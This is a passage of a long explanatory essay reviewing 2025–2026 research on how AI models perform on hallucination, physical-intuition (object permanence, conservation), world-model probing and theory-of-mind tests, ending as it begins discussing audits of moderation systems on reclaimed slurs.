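Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models without web access, which is its largest difference from ordinary use. A chatbot that can search may give far fewer false answers than the test suggests, but it still has to know what to look for. The paper gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly meant Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. AA-Omniscience measures only what a model does with its own memory, so measuring how well it decides when to search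 would require a separate test.

Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) uses archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra to track the hallucination rates it reported. On the afternoon of 3 September, the rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By early evening the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and the next day they were back to the original figures. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the way the test is run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. A few percentage points is a large variation for a rate of 4.2%.

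Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation barely described the test and did not give the number of questions. Outsiders therefore cannot work out why the same model scored 4.2% on OpenAI's test and 51% on AA-Omniscience. The two figures may be compatible, since a rate that counts errors among all answers will be far lower than one that excludes correct answers. OpenAI's questions may also have been easier. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the announcement, but its reported advantage varied from roughly threefold to nearly fivefold within a day.

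## Experiments on physical objects

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test models on facts that somebody has written down. People also know things they seldom write down, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Ordinary video contains many examples of this, so the proofs about arbitrary facts do not explain any errors models make about hidden objects.

### From infants to models

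Object permanence is the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. Solidity means that one solid object cannot pass through another. Conservation of quantity means that spreading out coins does not change how many there are, and pouring water into a narrower glass does not change how much there is.

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists show them possible and impossible events and measure how long they look at each. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that they expected something else. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such studies and reports that infants represent hidden objects from about three and a half months and notice violations of solidity within their first six months. Predicting what will happen seems to be harder. In 2000, Hood, Carey and Prasada reported that two-year-olds showed no knowledge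 of solidity and support when they had to predict the outcome of an event. Children reliably solve conservation tasks only from late childhood.

Researchers adapt these tests by asking a model that takes in images a multiple-choice question, or by giving a video generator the start of a scene and judging how it continues. They can also measure prediction error instead of looking time, since a model that predicts a ball will keep rolling should have a larger error when the ball vanishes. Generating a continuation is closer to the two-year-olds' task than to the infants', so a generator that fails may still have some of a four-month-old's understanding of objects.

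### A row of coins

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested conservation in 112 vision-language models, which take in images and text. In one of their videos, two rows contain the same number of coins, and someone spreads one row out. The model receives still frames from the video in order, often seven, and must say whether the upper row has more coins in the last frame, the lower row has more, or they are the same. The right answer is "the same". In a matching control video, the person also adds a coin to the row while spreading it, so that row has more. Software matches each reply to one of the three options and marks it wrong if it fits none.

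A model could answer both questions by counting the coins in the last frame. To answer the questions about volume, it has to follow the liquid being poured into a glass of a different shape, because only the pouring shows whether any liquid stayed behind.

The 384 videos, half of them controls, covered number, length, volume and size. Combining them with different prompts and frame selections produced 23,040 questions, and six people answered a sample of 864. The table compares these people with some of the models and with two simple strategies. In the last column, an answer counts only if the matching answer is also right.

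| | Quantity unchanged | Quantity changed | Average | Both videos of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 64% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 60% | 37% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| Guessing at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| Always answering "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

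A program that always answered "the same" would have beaten 93 of the 112 models on average accuracy. Random guesses would get both answers in a pair right only one time in nine, although Luo and colleagues use 33% as the chance level for pairs too. The leading models did much better than one in nine, but far worse than people.

The models' preference for "the same" comes largely from the wording of the questions. When the researchers replaced the frames with blank white images, 62 of the models answered "the same" to 86% of the questions for which it was correct. Showing them the real frames lowered this to about 60%. Neither showing more frames nor explaining conservation in the prompt reliably helped. Asking the models to describe the frames before answering lowered their scores on number and length.

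The researchers also examined the internal workings of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When it wrongly answered "the same", it gave more weight to the first frame, gave less to later ones, and was more confident than when it correctly noticed a change. This fits their view that such models recognise still images well but do not update what they have seen, although one model is weak evidence about the other 111.

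The newest commercial models in the table date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced them. The scores are good evidence about that generation, but we cannot infer from them how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

### Continuing a video

*WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives video generators the beginning of a scene and compares the continuation with what really happened, or with a physics simulation. One part of the benchmark has 469 videos about motion, object permanence, support and perspective. Software outlines each object in every frame. The score is the area where the true and generated outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

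On real videos about object permanence, five versions of Nvidia's Cosmos had overlap scores between 0.31 and 0.37. These scores can't be read as the share of videos the models got right, because a ball that comes out from behind a pillar correctly but slightly late may lose nearly all its overlap. The measure also has no obvious chance level. Upadhyay and colleagues report no human score for the task, but they asked 50 people to rate the generated videos, and the ratings for quality of motion correlated strongly with the overlap scores (*r* = 0.85).

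The other part, with 279 videos, is easier to interpret because it measures physical quantities. On real footage of falling objects, the software estimates gravity at 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true 9.81. When the generators continued simulated scenes of objects falling straight down, Cosmos-2.5 averaged 10.5, but its results varied widely between videos. Kling 3.0 averaged 5.8 and Runway Gen-4.5 only 1.2. In CogVideoX's videos, objects accelerated slightly upwards on average. The last three models start from a single image, which cannot show how fast an object is already moving, so some of their error comes from missing information. Several models also made honey, which has a viscosity of about 14 pascal-seconds, behave like a liquid with a viscosity below 3.

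The models mostly drew believable paths, such as a smooth arc for a thrown object, but got the speed wrong. Models from different companies also tended to confuse the same pairs of materials. Upadhyay and colleagues suspect that training on large datasets leads the models to represent physics in similar ways.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer video generators and tried to train the missing knowledge into one. They designed 150 kinds of animated scene about object permanence and solidity and made 10,000 examples of each. They trained PWM-WROP, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano, on these 1.5 million clips, then compared it with 13 other video models on 300 new clips.

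In one scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front cup. The turntable makes half a turn, and the model has to show someone lifting the cup that is now at the back. PWM-WROP did this correctly. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then showed the front cup being lifted, with the ball under it. In another scene, a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 Prime all showed the ball passing through.

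Twenty people compared pairs of continuations without knowing which model had made them. PWM-WROP came third with a rating of 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. The next-best model that continues a video from its last frame, Grok Imagine, scored 1,457. With that gap, raters would prefer PWM-WROP to Grok Imagine about 78% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this lead came from the training, because the comparison omitted the original Cosmos3-Nano. The ratings are also based on only about 50 comparisons per model, and they are relative, so even the winner could be wrong in many scenes. PWM-WROP ranked first when a moving screen hid stationary objects but eighth when objects collided. Half of the competitors were editing models, which repaint the frames they receive and may be unable to show what happens next. That limitation does not explain why one of them,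 Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, turned a rack of pool balls into twelve or more before the cue ball arrived.

### What a video model keeps of a hidden ball

A model can keep track of a hidden object and still generate a wrong video, because drawing the object is a separate task. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore examines the internal states of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The model has an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and a predictor, which fills in the numbers for the parts that the encoder did not receive.

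The researchers made simple animations in which a ball rolled along a row and then entered a region that they withheld from the encoder. The predictor filled in that region. They also encoded two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball rolled on and one in which it vanished, and checked which one the prediction resembled more. They used 60 scenes for each point in time. An uninformative test would favour each version half the time, but a model with no memory would fill the region with background, so its prediction would resemble the version without the ball. They therefore compared the results with scenes that never contained a ball.

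At the moment the ball disappeared, the middle-sized version of V-JEPA 2 predicted a ball in 92% of scenes, compared with 30% of scenes that had never contained one. About a quarter of a second later, it predicted the ball in none. It did better when the ball had stopped before being hidden, predicting it in 41% of scenes on average after the first half-second, but copying the last view would have scored about 97%. When a box closed over the ball and moved away, the model predicted the ball inside the box in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds.

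The encoder's output still contained information about whether there was a ball in the closed box. A simple classifier could use that output to detect whether the ball was there with at least 91% accuracy for the next three and a half seconds. The predictor made little use of this information, though a weak trace of the ball remained in its output.

The result depends on how much of the surroundings the test hides. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90% of each video hidden, but the main test hid only the ball's path. When the test also hid 90% of the surroundings, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. The researchers suggest that when neighbouring areas are visible, the predictor uses them instead of earlier frames to fill the gap. All these scenes were computer-generated, and the test has yet to be repeated on film of real objects disappearing from view.

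Other kinds of models had related weaknesses. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, retained almost no information. An early Cosmos model, which predicts video tokens one after another, predicted that a ball would be in a stationary box two seconds later, but not in a moving box.

After only 3,000 further training steps on animated boxes, V-JEPA 2's predictor predicted the ball in the moving box in every scene where a ball had gone in, and still in none where it had not. The same program had drawn the training and test scenes, but with backgrounds from real video, the model still predicted the ball correctly in 85–97% of scenes. The retrained model may apply what it learned too rigidly. When Xie and Alanwar showed it at the end of a clip that the ball was missing, it still predicted the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap.

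They also found that a standard benchmark, IntPhys-2019, could not show whether a model had learned permanence. It uses pairs of possible and impossible videos and checks whether the model's prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Training on boxes raised the score from 84% to 93%. But training on similar scenes without the box exercise raised it to 94%, and even training on scenes where every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 89%.

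### Whether interaction helps

The embodiment argument holds that intelligence develops through perceiving and acting. If so, a model that learns by trying things should understand objects better than one that only sees correct answers. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* They mainly used Qwen3-VL, a model with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights), and pictures of towers of two to four blocks.

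In one task, the model sees a picture of a tower whose top block is off-centre and outputs how far to move the block. In interactive training, the model generates 16 answers for each picture and is rewarded for those that leave the tower stable and the block near the centre. The other version of the training shows the model the best answer. Both versions used 10,000 pictures, and both produced nearly perfect scores on new pictures of the same kind, 20 out of 20.

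Neither kind of training transferred reliably. When the misplaced block stood on the floor beside the tower, the models again had to give a sideways distance, but a larger one, and both scored slightly below zero. They did better at judging whether a tower was stable, which depends on the same distance. The model trained on examples got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's table gives 79% for the interactive model but its text gives 62%, so it is unclear whether that model did better. Models trained directly on judging stability got about 60% right on photographs of real wooden towers with either kind of training, and people did better.

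The interaction in this study was very limited. The model output a number and received a score, but it was never shown the block falling. In a further experiment, the model was shown the results of two earlier moves, but it had not chosen those moves, and what it learned did not transfer even to the single-picture version of the task. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. The study is evidence against the idea that rewards for successful actions are enough, but it hardly tests what a robot might learn from months of handling objects.

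### Looking for a world model inside a network

The tower experiment also shows why it is hard to infer a model's abilities from its internal activity. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could predict a tower's stability almost perfectly from the original model's internal activity, yet the model's own answers were much less accurate. A few pixels in the picture are enough to show whether the tower is stable, so the information was present even though the model did not use it.

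The best-known search for a world model used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves, which depend on where all the discs lie.

The researchers then trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes succeeded, but they could have been detecting information that the model did not use. The researchers therefore altered the internal activity so that the probes' predictions matched a different board. In many cases the model's next moves changed to fit that board, which is much stronger evidence that it used the representation than the probes' success alone.

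At first, only complicated probes worked well, which raised the concern that the probe was working out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this concern. The model alternates between the two players and records each disc as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. When researchers looked for this, a weighted sum was enough to read the board, and simple arithmetic on the internal activity could change the model's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

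Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, object that many different things may be readable from a model's activity, and a probe cannot tell which of them guides the model in a new task. They propose watching how the model learns from a little new data. For Othello, they give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a small sample of games, and see what labels it gives to others. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two numbers:

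- how often two games that lead to the same board get the same label, which should be high
- how often two games that lead to different boards get the same label, which should be much lower

A model that gave everything the same label would score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, so they often treated different boards with the same legal moves as similar. This does not refute the earlier experiments, because the model may represent the whole board and still rely on legal moves, the only thing its training rewarded, when it learns something new.

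Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to planets. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to both masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The model predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found nonsensical formulas that differed between sets of solar systems.

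The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape before Newton explained them by gravity. The model therefore did not need to represent forces to predict accurately, and its failure to represent them may be due more to the task than to a limit on what such models can learn.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the design of the experiment. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. It began training with no information that tokens 3,500 and 3,501 were next to each other in space, and even after 20 billion tokens of data it had learned only a rough map of space. In the model's internal representation, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could not work out the distances on which gravity depends.

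They gave a similar model ordinary numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit how much of the past it could use. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*x*<sub>next</sub> ≈ 2*x*<sub>now</sub> − *x*<sub>before</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

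where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions has to work out *a*, whereas one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the curve. With the shorter history, Liu and colleagues found representations of force inside the model.

This shows that the architecture can learn Newton's account from data. It is weaker evidence that a general-purpose model would do so unaided, because the researchers cut the model's history to two positions knowing that two were enough. Someone studying an undiscovered law would not know how much history to remove, and a language model with so short a memory could not follow a conversation.

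### Whether the failures shrink

Larger models of the same kind were often no better. Among the open models in the conservation test, which had between 1 and 76 billion parameters, size explained about 2% of the variation in scores when the quantity stayed the same and 24% when it changed. In the main test of V-JEPA 2, all three sizes lost track of the moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. On *WorldBench*'s real videos, Cosmos-2 averaged 0.34 with 14 billion parameters and 0.38 with 2 billion. These size ranges are narrow, and none includes the largest commercial models.

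Changes in training had much larger effects. Besides the exercise with boxes, Xie and Alanwar continued training V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video, hiding the same kind of regions as before. The smallest version then kept track of a hidden moving ball for between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds. They could not say which difference from the original training was responsible, but learning by prediction evidently does not prevent a model from keeping track of hidden objects. Luo and colleagues doubt that further training of this sort would fix the conservation failures, because a model trained on physical common sense failed in much the same way. They did not train a model on conservation itself, so the question remains open.

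These failures are therefore not inherent in learning from data, at least for object permanence. Waiting for larger models is also not enough, since Seedance 2.5, MiniMax H3 and Wan 3.0 Prime still showed a ball passing through a hole half its size in 2026. It is still uncertain whether the training teaches a general rule or only how to handle one kind of scene. The block-tower models learned their own task almost perfectly but failed when the block started further away. To check this for their boxes, Xie and Alanwar propose testing the retrained model on scenes drawn by a different program.

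## Experiments on beliefs, intentions and social situations

A person's beliefs can't be observed directly from any angle, unlike a ball hidden behind a sofa. Other people infer them from what the person has seen, heard and done, and then use them to predict what the person will do next. This ability is called theory of mind, and children develop it between about four and six years old.

### The false-belief test

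The standard test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble. Someone who thinks only about where the marble is will say she will look in the box. If Anne had left the marble alone, both ways of thinking would give the same answer, so the test works only if Sally's belief is false.

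Harder versions involve beliefs about beliefs. In a story from *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car. While she queues, he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she does not hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot instead and apologises that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. Leo is surprised when he opens the bag and finds the robot. To explain his surprise, a reader has to realise that Leo wrongly believes his mother heard him, and so thought the robots had sold out.

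Early results looked impressive. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved false-belief stories about as often as six-year-old children. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues gave it a wider set of tests. According to Keller and Eisenmann, it matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In one familiar kind of story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and believes it. Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but a version of GPT-3 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. The model had apparently learned how stories about misleading labels usually end. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this kind of success to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues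 from its questioner.

Current models handle such changes much better. Ullman's stories have been online for years and may be in the training data, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones with the same kinds of alteration. Models trained to reason before answering handled altered stories and changed wording consistently better. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably, rather than having acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

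In another test, a character believes that an object is in a blue container when it is in a red one, and the model has to estimate how likely the character is to look in each. People who know the true location tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100%, however much reasoning effort it used. The older GPT-4o sometimes chose whichever container now stood where the blue one had been.

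Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 399 stories and counted a story as correct only if the model answered every question about it. Claude Opus 4.7 got 93% right and GPT-5.4 got 87%, compared with 76% for people. On stories like Leo's, Claude got 57%, GPT-5.4 got 48% and people got 25%. That category seems to contain only 21 stories, and adding illustrations halved Claude's score while raising GPT-5.4's, so the ranking means little. The low human score also suggests that the stories were confusing or the marking was strict.

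### Stating a belief and using it

A model can know what Sally believes without using that knowledge when it matters. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues designed a test called SimpleToM to detect this. In one of its stories, a can of crisps in a supermarket contains mould, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The test asks three kinds of question:

- Does Mary know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
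- If she pays, is that reasonable?

All the answers depend on Mary being unable to see into a closed can. If a model answers that Mary is unaware of the mould but then predicts that she will report it, it has identified her belief without using it to predict her action.

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports SimpleToM scores for three OpenAI models, with and without the character's mental state in the prompt. Including it raised o3's score from 76% to 97% and GPT-5's from 74% to 99%. These two models could evidently reason from the mental state when it was given, but they often failed to consider it unprompted. GPT-4o improved only from 67% to 74%, so it had trouble using the mental state even when the prompt stated it.

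### The dispute over what the tests measure

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap makes most theory-of-mind tests for language models "broken". They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. When psychologists test people, testing literal theory of mind is enough because they can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also act on it. Riemer and colleagues say that researchers cannot assume this of a language model.

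Their evidence comes from rock, paper, scissors. A model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. A win earned one point, a draw nothing, and a loss cost one point. The researchers measured regret, the number of points a player loses by not playing the best response:

regret = Σ (*r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *r*\*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the best response earns in round *t* and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the model earned. Always playing paper against rock has a regret of zero. Choosing at random wins as often as it loses, so its regret averages one point per round.

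When asked, Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.05 per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, hardly better than choosing at random. Mixtral, the best language model in this test, had a regret of 0.54, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that kept a table of results.

People use shortcuts too, as in the curse of knowledge and the mistakes they made in stories like Leo's. If an occasional wrong answer showed that someone had no theory of mind, most adults would have none. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the transparent bag alone that models have no theory of mind. It is a weaker reply to Riemer and colleagues, because few adults would keep choosing at random against an opponent who had played rock fifty times in a row. But the models they tested are now several generations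 old, so researchers have to check whether newer ones still show the gap between predicting and acting.

### Giving someone a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, measured the gap directly by reversing the Sally story. The model is told what the characters should end up believing and has to bring this about by moving people and objects. For example, Olivia must believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. One solution is to take Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and move the laptop to reception while she is away. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

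The researchers gave 600 tasks to six models and 15 tasks to each of 40 people. They also turned every task into a story with questions about who believed what. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. The table shows the results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| | Answered the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
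| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but succeeded at only about a third of the tasks when it had to act, which supports Riemer and colleagues. GPT-5 did equally well at both, so the gap is not inherent in language models. But GPT-5's answers predicted its actions poorly. It completed 74 tasks after getting the matching questions wrong, and failed 62 after getting them right.

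The comparison with people is less certain. The human participants used a drag-and-drop display rather than text, because people in a pilot study had done badly with text alone. They were also paid, took part online and had passed two practice tasks. Their success varied less than the models' with the story's setting, such as a hotel or a hospital. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more than people on associations between words.

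### Choosing the same word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test in which two copies of a model have to cooperate without communicating. Each copy gets a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they choose the same word. If one is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", the best choice depends on what each copy knows about the other.

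| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon knows only their own profession, and the tailor can take this into account |
| Neither player | Bicycle | The other words stand out only to someone with a particular profession |

Each player is also told what the other knows. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time.

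Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading commercial model in the test, chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so in only 20–30% of games when one player knew, usually because the informed player didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither knew, most models nearly always failed unless the prompt told them to consider the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini struggled without that instruction. Typically, the tailor chose "fabric", as if it were the obvious word for everybody.

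The researchers also found many games in which the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words. However, this was a pilot study with only ten sets of professions and words, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. No people played the game, so we do not know how often two strangers would both choose "bicycle".

### Longer games and failures in real teams

Games with many turns are closer to ordinary social life, but it is harder to tell why a player wins or loses. *MINDGAMES* (May 2026) describes a competition in which 944 AI agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games of four kinds. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among battlefields. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, players can talk before deciding whether to cooperate. In Codenames, players give one-word clues to a partner, and in Secret Mafia, a hidden minority tries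 to keep the villagers from voting them out.

Many agents failed by breaking the rules before their social skill could matter. In the final stage, at least one agent broke the rules in 39% of Codenames games and 50% of Secret Mafia games. All the Codenames errors were illegal clues that gave away a hidden word. In Secret Mafia, agents made invalid moves and sometimes tried to protect players who had already been eliminated. An agent could therefore rise in the Secret Mafia rankings by following the rules while its opponents broke them. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced invalid moves with a default move.

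Winning does not always require understanding the other players either. One team trained a network with only 6.8 million parameters to play Colonel Blotto, using language models as its teachers, and it won 78% of its games. Some losses may also have had little to do with ability, since several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie when they played the mafia. Playing a villager seems to be a better test, because villagers must work out from conversation who is lying. One team's agent won 16% of its games as a villager at first and 60% after later improvements. It won about 90% as the mafia, who know everyone's side.

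Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, started from real failures in a public collection of records from teams of AI agents working on tasks such as writing software. In one record, a coding agent wrote a time such as 9:30 in a field that accepts only a whole number of hours, and a testing agent checked the schedule without noticing the error. The researchers turned this into a question about what the coding agent wrongly believed and what the testing agent should have done.

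They examined 242 records that earlier researchers had labelled as failures of coordination between agents, but could turn only 39 into clear questions of this kind. In many of the others, agents repeated themselves or the software had conflicting settings. Most of what looks like misunderstanding between AI agents may therefore have other causes, though 36 of the 39 usable records came from a single software system.

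Ishfaq and Melo then tried to train a small model on the 39 questions. Its score on 28 new questions was 2 both before and after training. They had set the learning rate so low that the model hardly changed, so this result doesn't show whether such training works. They also scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could fail.

### Training a model to reason about people

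Wu and colleagues carried out a more informative training experiment in March 2026. They first wrote 800 multiple-choice questions, called ToMBench-Hard, with details designed to mislead models that rely on shortcuts. Human experts got 87% right according to the paper's text, or 89% according to its table, while o3 got 59%.

They used 700 of the questions to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. One version was rewarded mainly for correct answers, and the other was also rewarded for following four steps: noticing social cues, interpreting them, working out people's goals and choosing a response. Other AI models judged whether the steps were in order and supported by the story, and a penalty discouraged rambling. The researchers tested both versions on the remaining 100 questions and on tests written by others.

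| Test | Before training | Rewarded for answers | Rewarded for answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard, 100 new questions | 40% | 50% | 63% |
| SimpleToM: using what someone knows | 62% | 94% | 97% |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about beliefs | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| EmoBench: emotions | 59% | 70% | 70% |
| MotiveBench: motives | 69% | 89% | 88% |
| TactfulToM: white lies | 47% | 49% | 51% |
| SocialIQA: social common sense | 77% | 78% | 78% |

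The training carried over to other tests, but unevenly. It closed nearly the whole gap between stating a belief and using it on SimpleToM, whose questions were not part of the training, but barely helped with white lies or social common sense. Rewarding correct answers raised the average on the six outside tests from 61% to 74%, and also rewarding the reasoning raised it only to 76%. The reasoning reward mattered more for a smaller model with four billion parameters, whose average rose from 61% to 68% with the answer reward alone and to 73% with both.

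Even the best version scored well below humans on ToMBench-Hard, and with only 100 test questions, its 63% score has a margin of error of about ten points. Still, training on a few hundred questions removed many errors without a larger model or more pretraining, so those errors were not inherent in learning from text.

It is harder to say whether the training taught social understanding or the habits of people who write such tests. Wu and colleagues discuss a question about a robot called Grimmo, which has lived underground all its life and has never seen the sky or a human. Grimmo stretches out its arms and spins, and the test-taker must choose whether it is imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or "a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind". The official answer is the mushroom, because Grimmo cannot have seen the others. But the story, as they print it, mentions neither wind nor a moving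 mushroom. A test-taker can reach this answer by ruling out the alternatives, without having a good idea of what Grimmo is thinking.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Passing the original Sally story is now weak evidence, since a model may have read hundreds of versions of it. Passing a new story with a transparent bag is better evidence that the model keeps track of what a character can see. To cause a false belief, as GPT-5 did in most of its tasks, a model must also use that information in a plan. Together, such results make it hard to maintain that the leading models only match familiar stories, whether or not they understand Sally in Searle's sense. But a model that passes these tests may still fail to consider someone's beliefs when nobody has asked about them, as GPT-5 did in most of its failures on SimpleToM.

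Researchers can learn from a failure only after ruling out simpler causes. They can put the missing belief in the prompt, check that the model has understood the rules, or ask it to act instead of answering a question. If it still fails, as GPT-4o often did on SimpleToM, the problem is probably in its reasoning about people. Even that result may soon be out of date, and none of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

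The test stories are simpler than real social situations, and better models will not change that. The narrator says who was in the room and who failed to hear, and usually leaves out everything else. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the characters go wherever the model sends them, and none of them has a reason to want Olivia to be wrong about the laptop. Real people can refuse, suspect a trick, or pretend to believe something. The tests also need one correct answer, but people from different cultures or families may disagree about whether a remark was kind.

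Most importantly, the stories contain the information needed to answer the questions about them. But a model given a joke between friends without their history may have to guess how they meant it, however well it reasons about beliefs.

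## Audits of AI systems that judge the social meaning of what people write

"You bitches are late again" is an insult if a man writes it to women he manages, but it may be affectionate if a woman writes it to her closest friends. A moderation system cannot distinguish these cases from those five words alone. It also needs information about who wrote them, who was supposed to read them, how these people usually talk to each other, and whether the readers mind being called "bitches". Theory-of-mind tests include such details in the story, but on social media they may be in profiles and old conversations, or not recorded at all.

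The friends' message is an example of reclamation, in which members of a group adopt a slur used against them as a sign of pride or solidarity. A platform that removes hate speech can easily remove reclaimed slurs too, and so silence the people its rules should protect. Many platforms have relied on Perspective API, which scores texts for qualities such as toxicity. Its developers are now retiring it, and platforms are turning to language models.

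### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here a slur against gay men). They recruited 21 people from the groups these slurs target, mostly through networks of AI researchers, and each person labelled the posts for one slur. The annotators said whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

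Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then tested eight AI systems and Perspective API on these posts. Four of the eight were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama) and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard). All are several generations old. They compared each system's verdict, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the annotators' majority view, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

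They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

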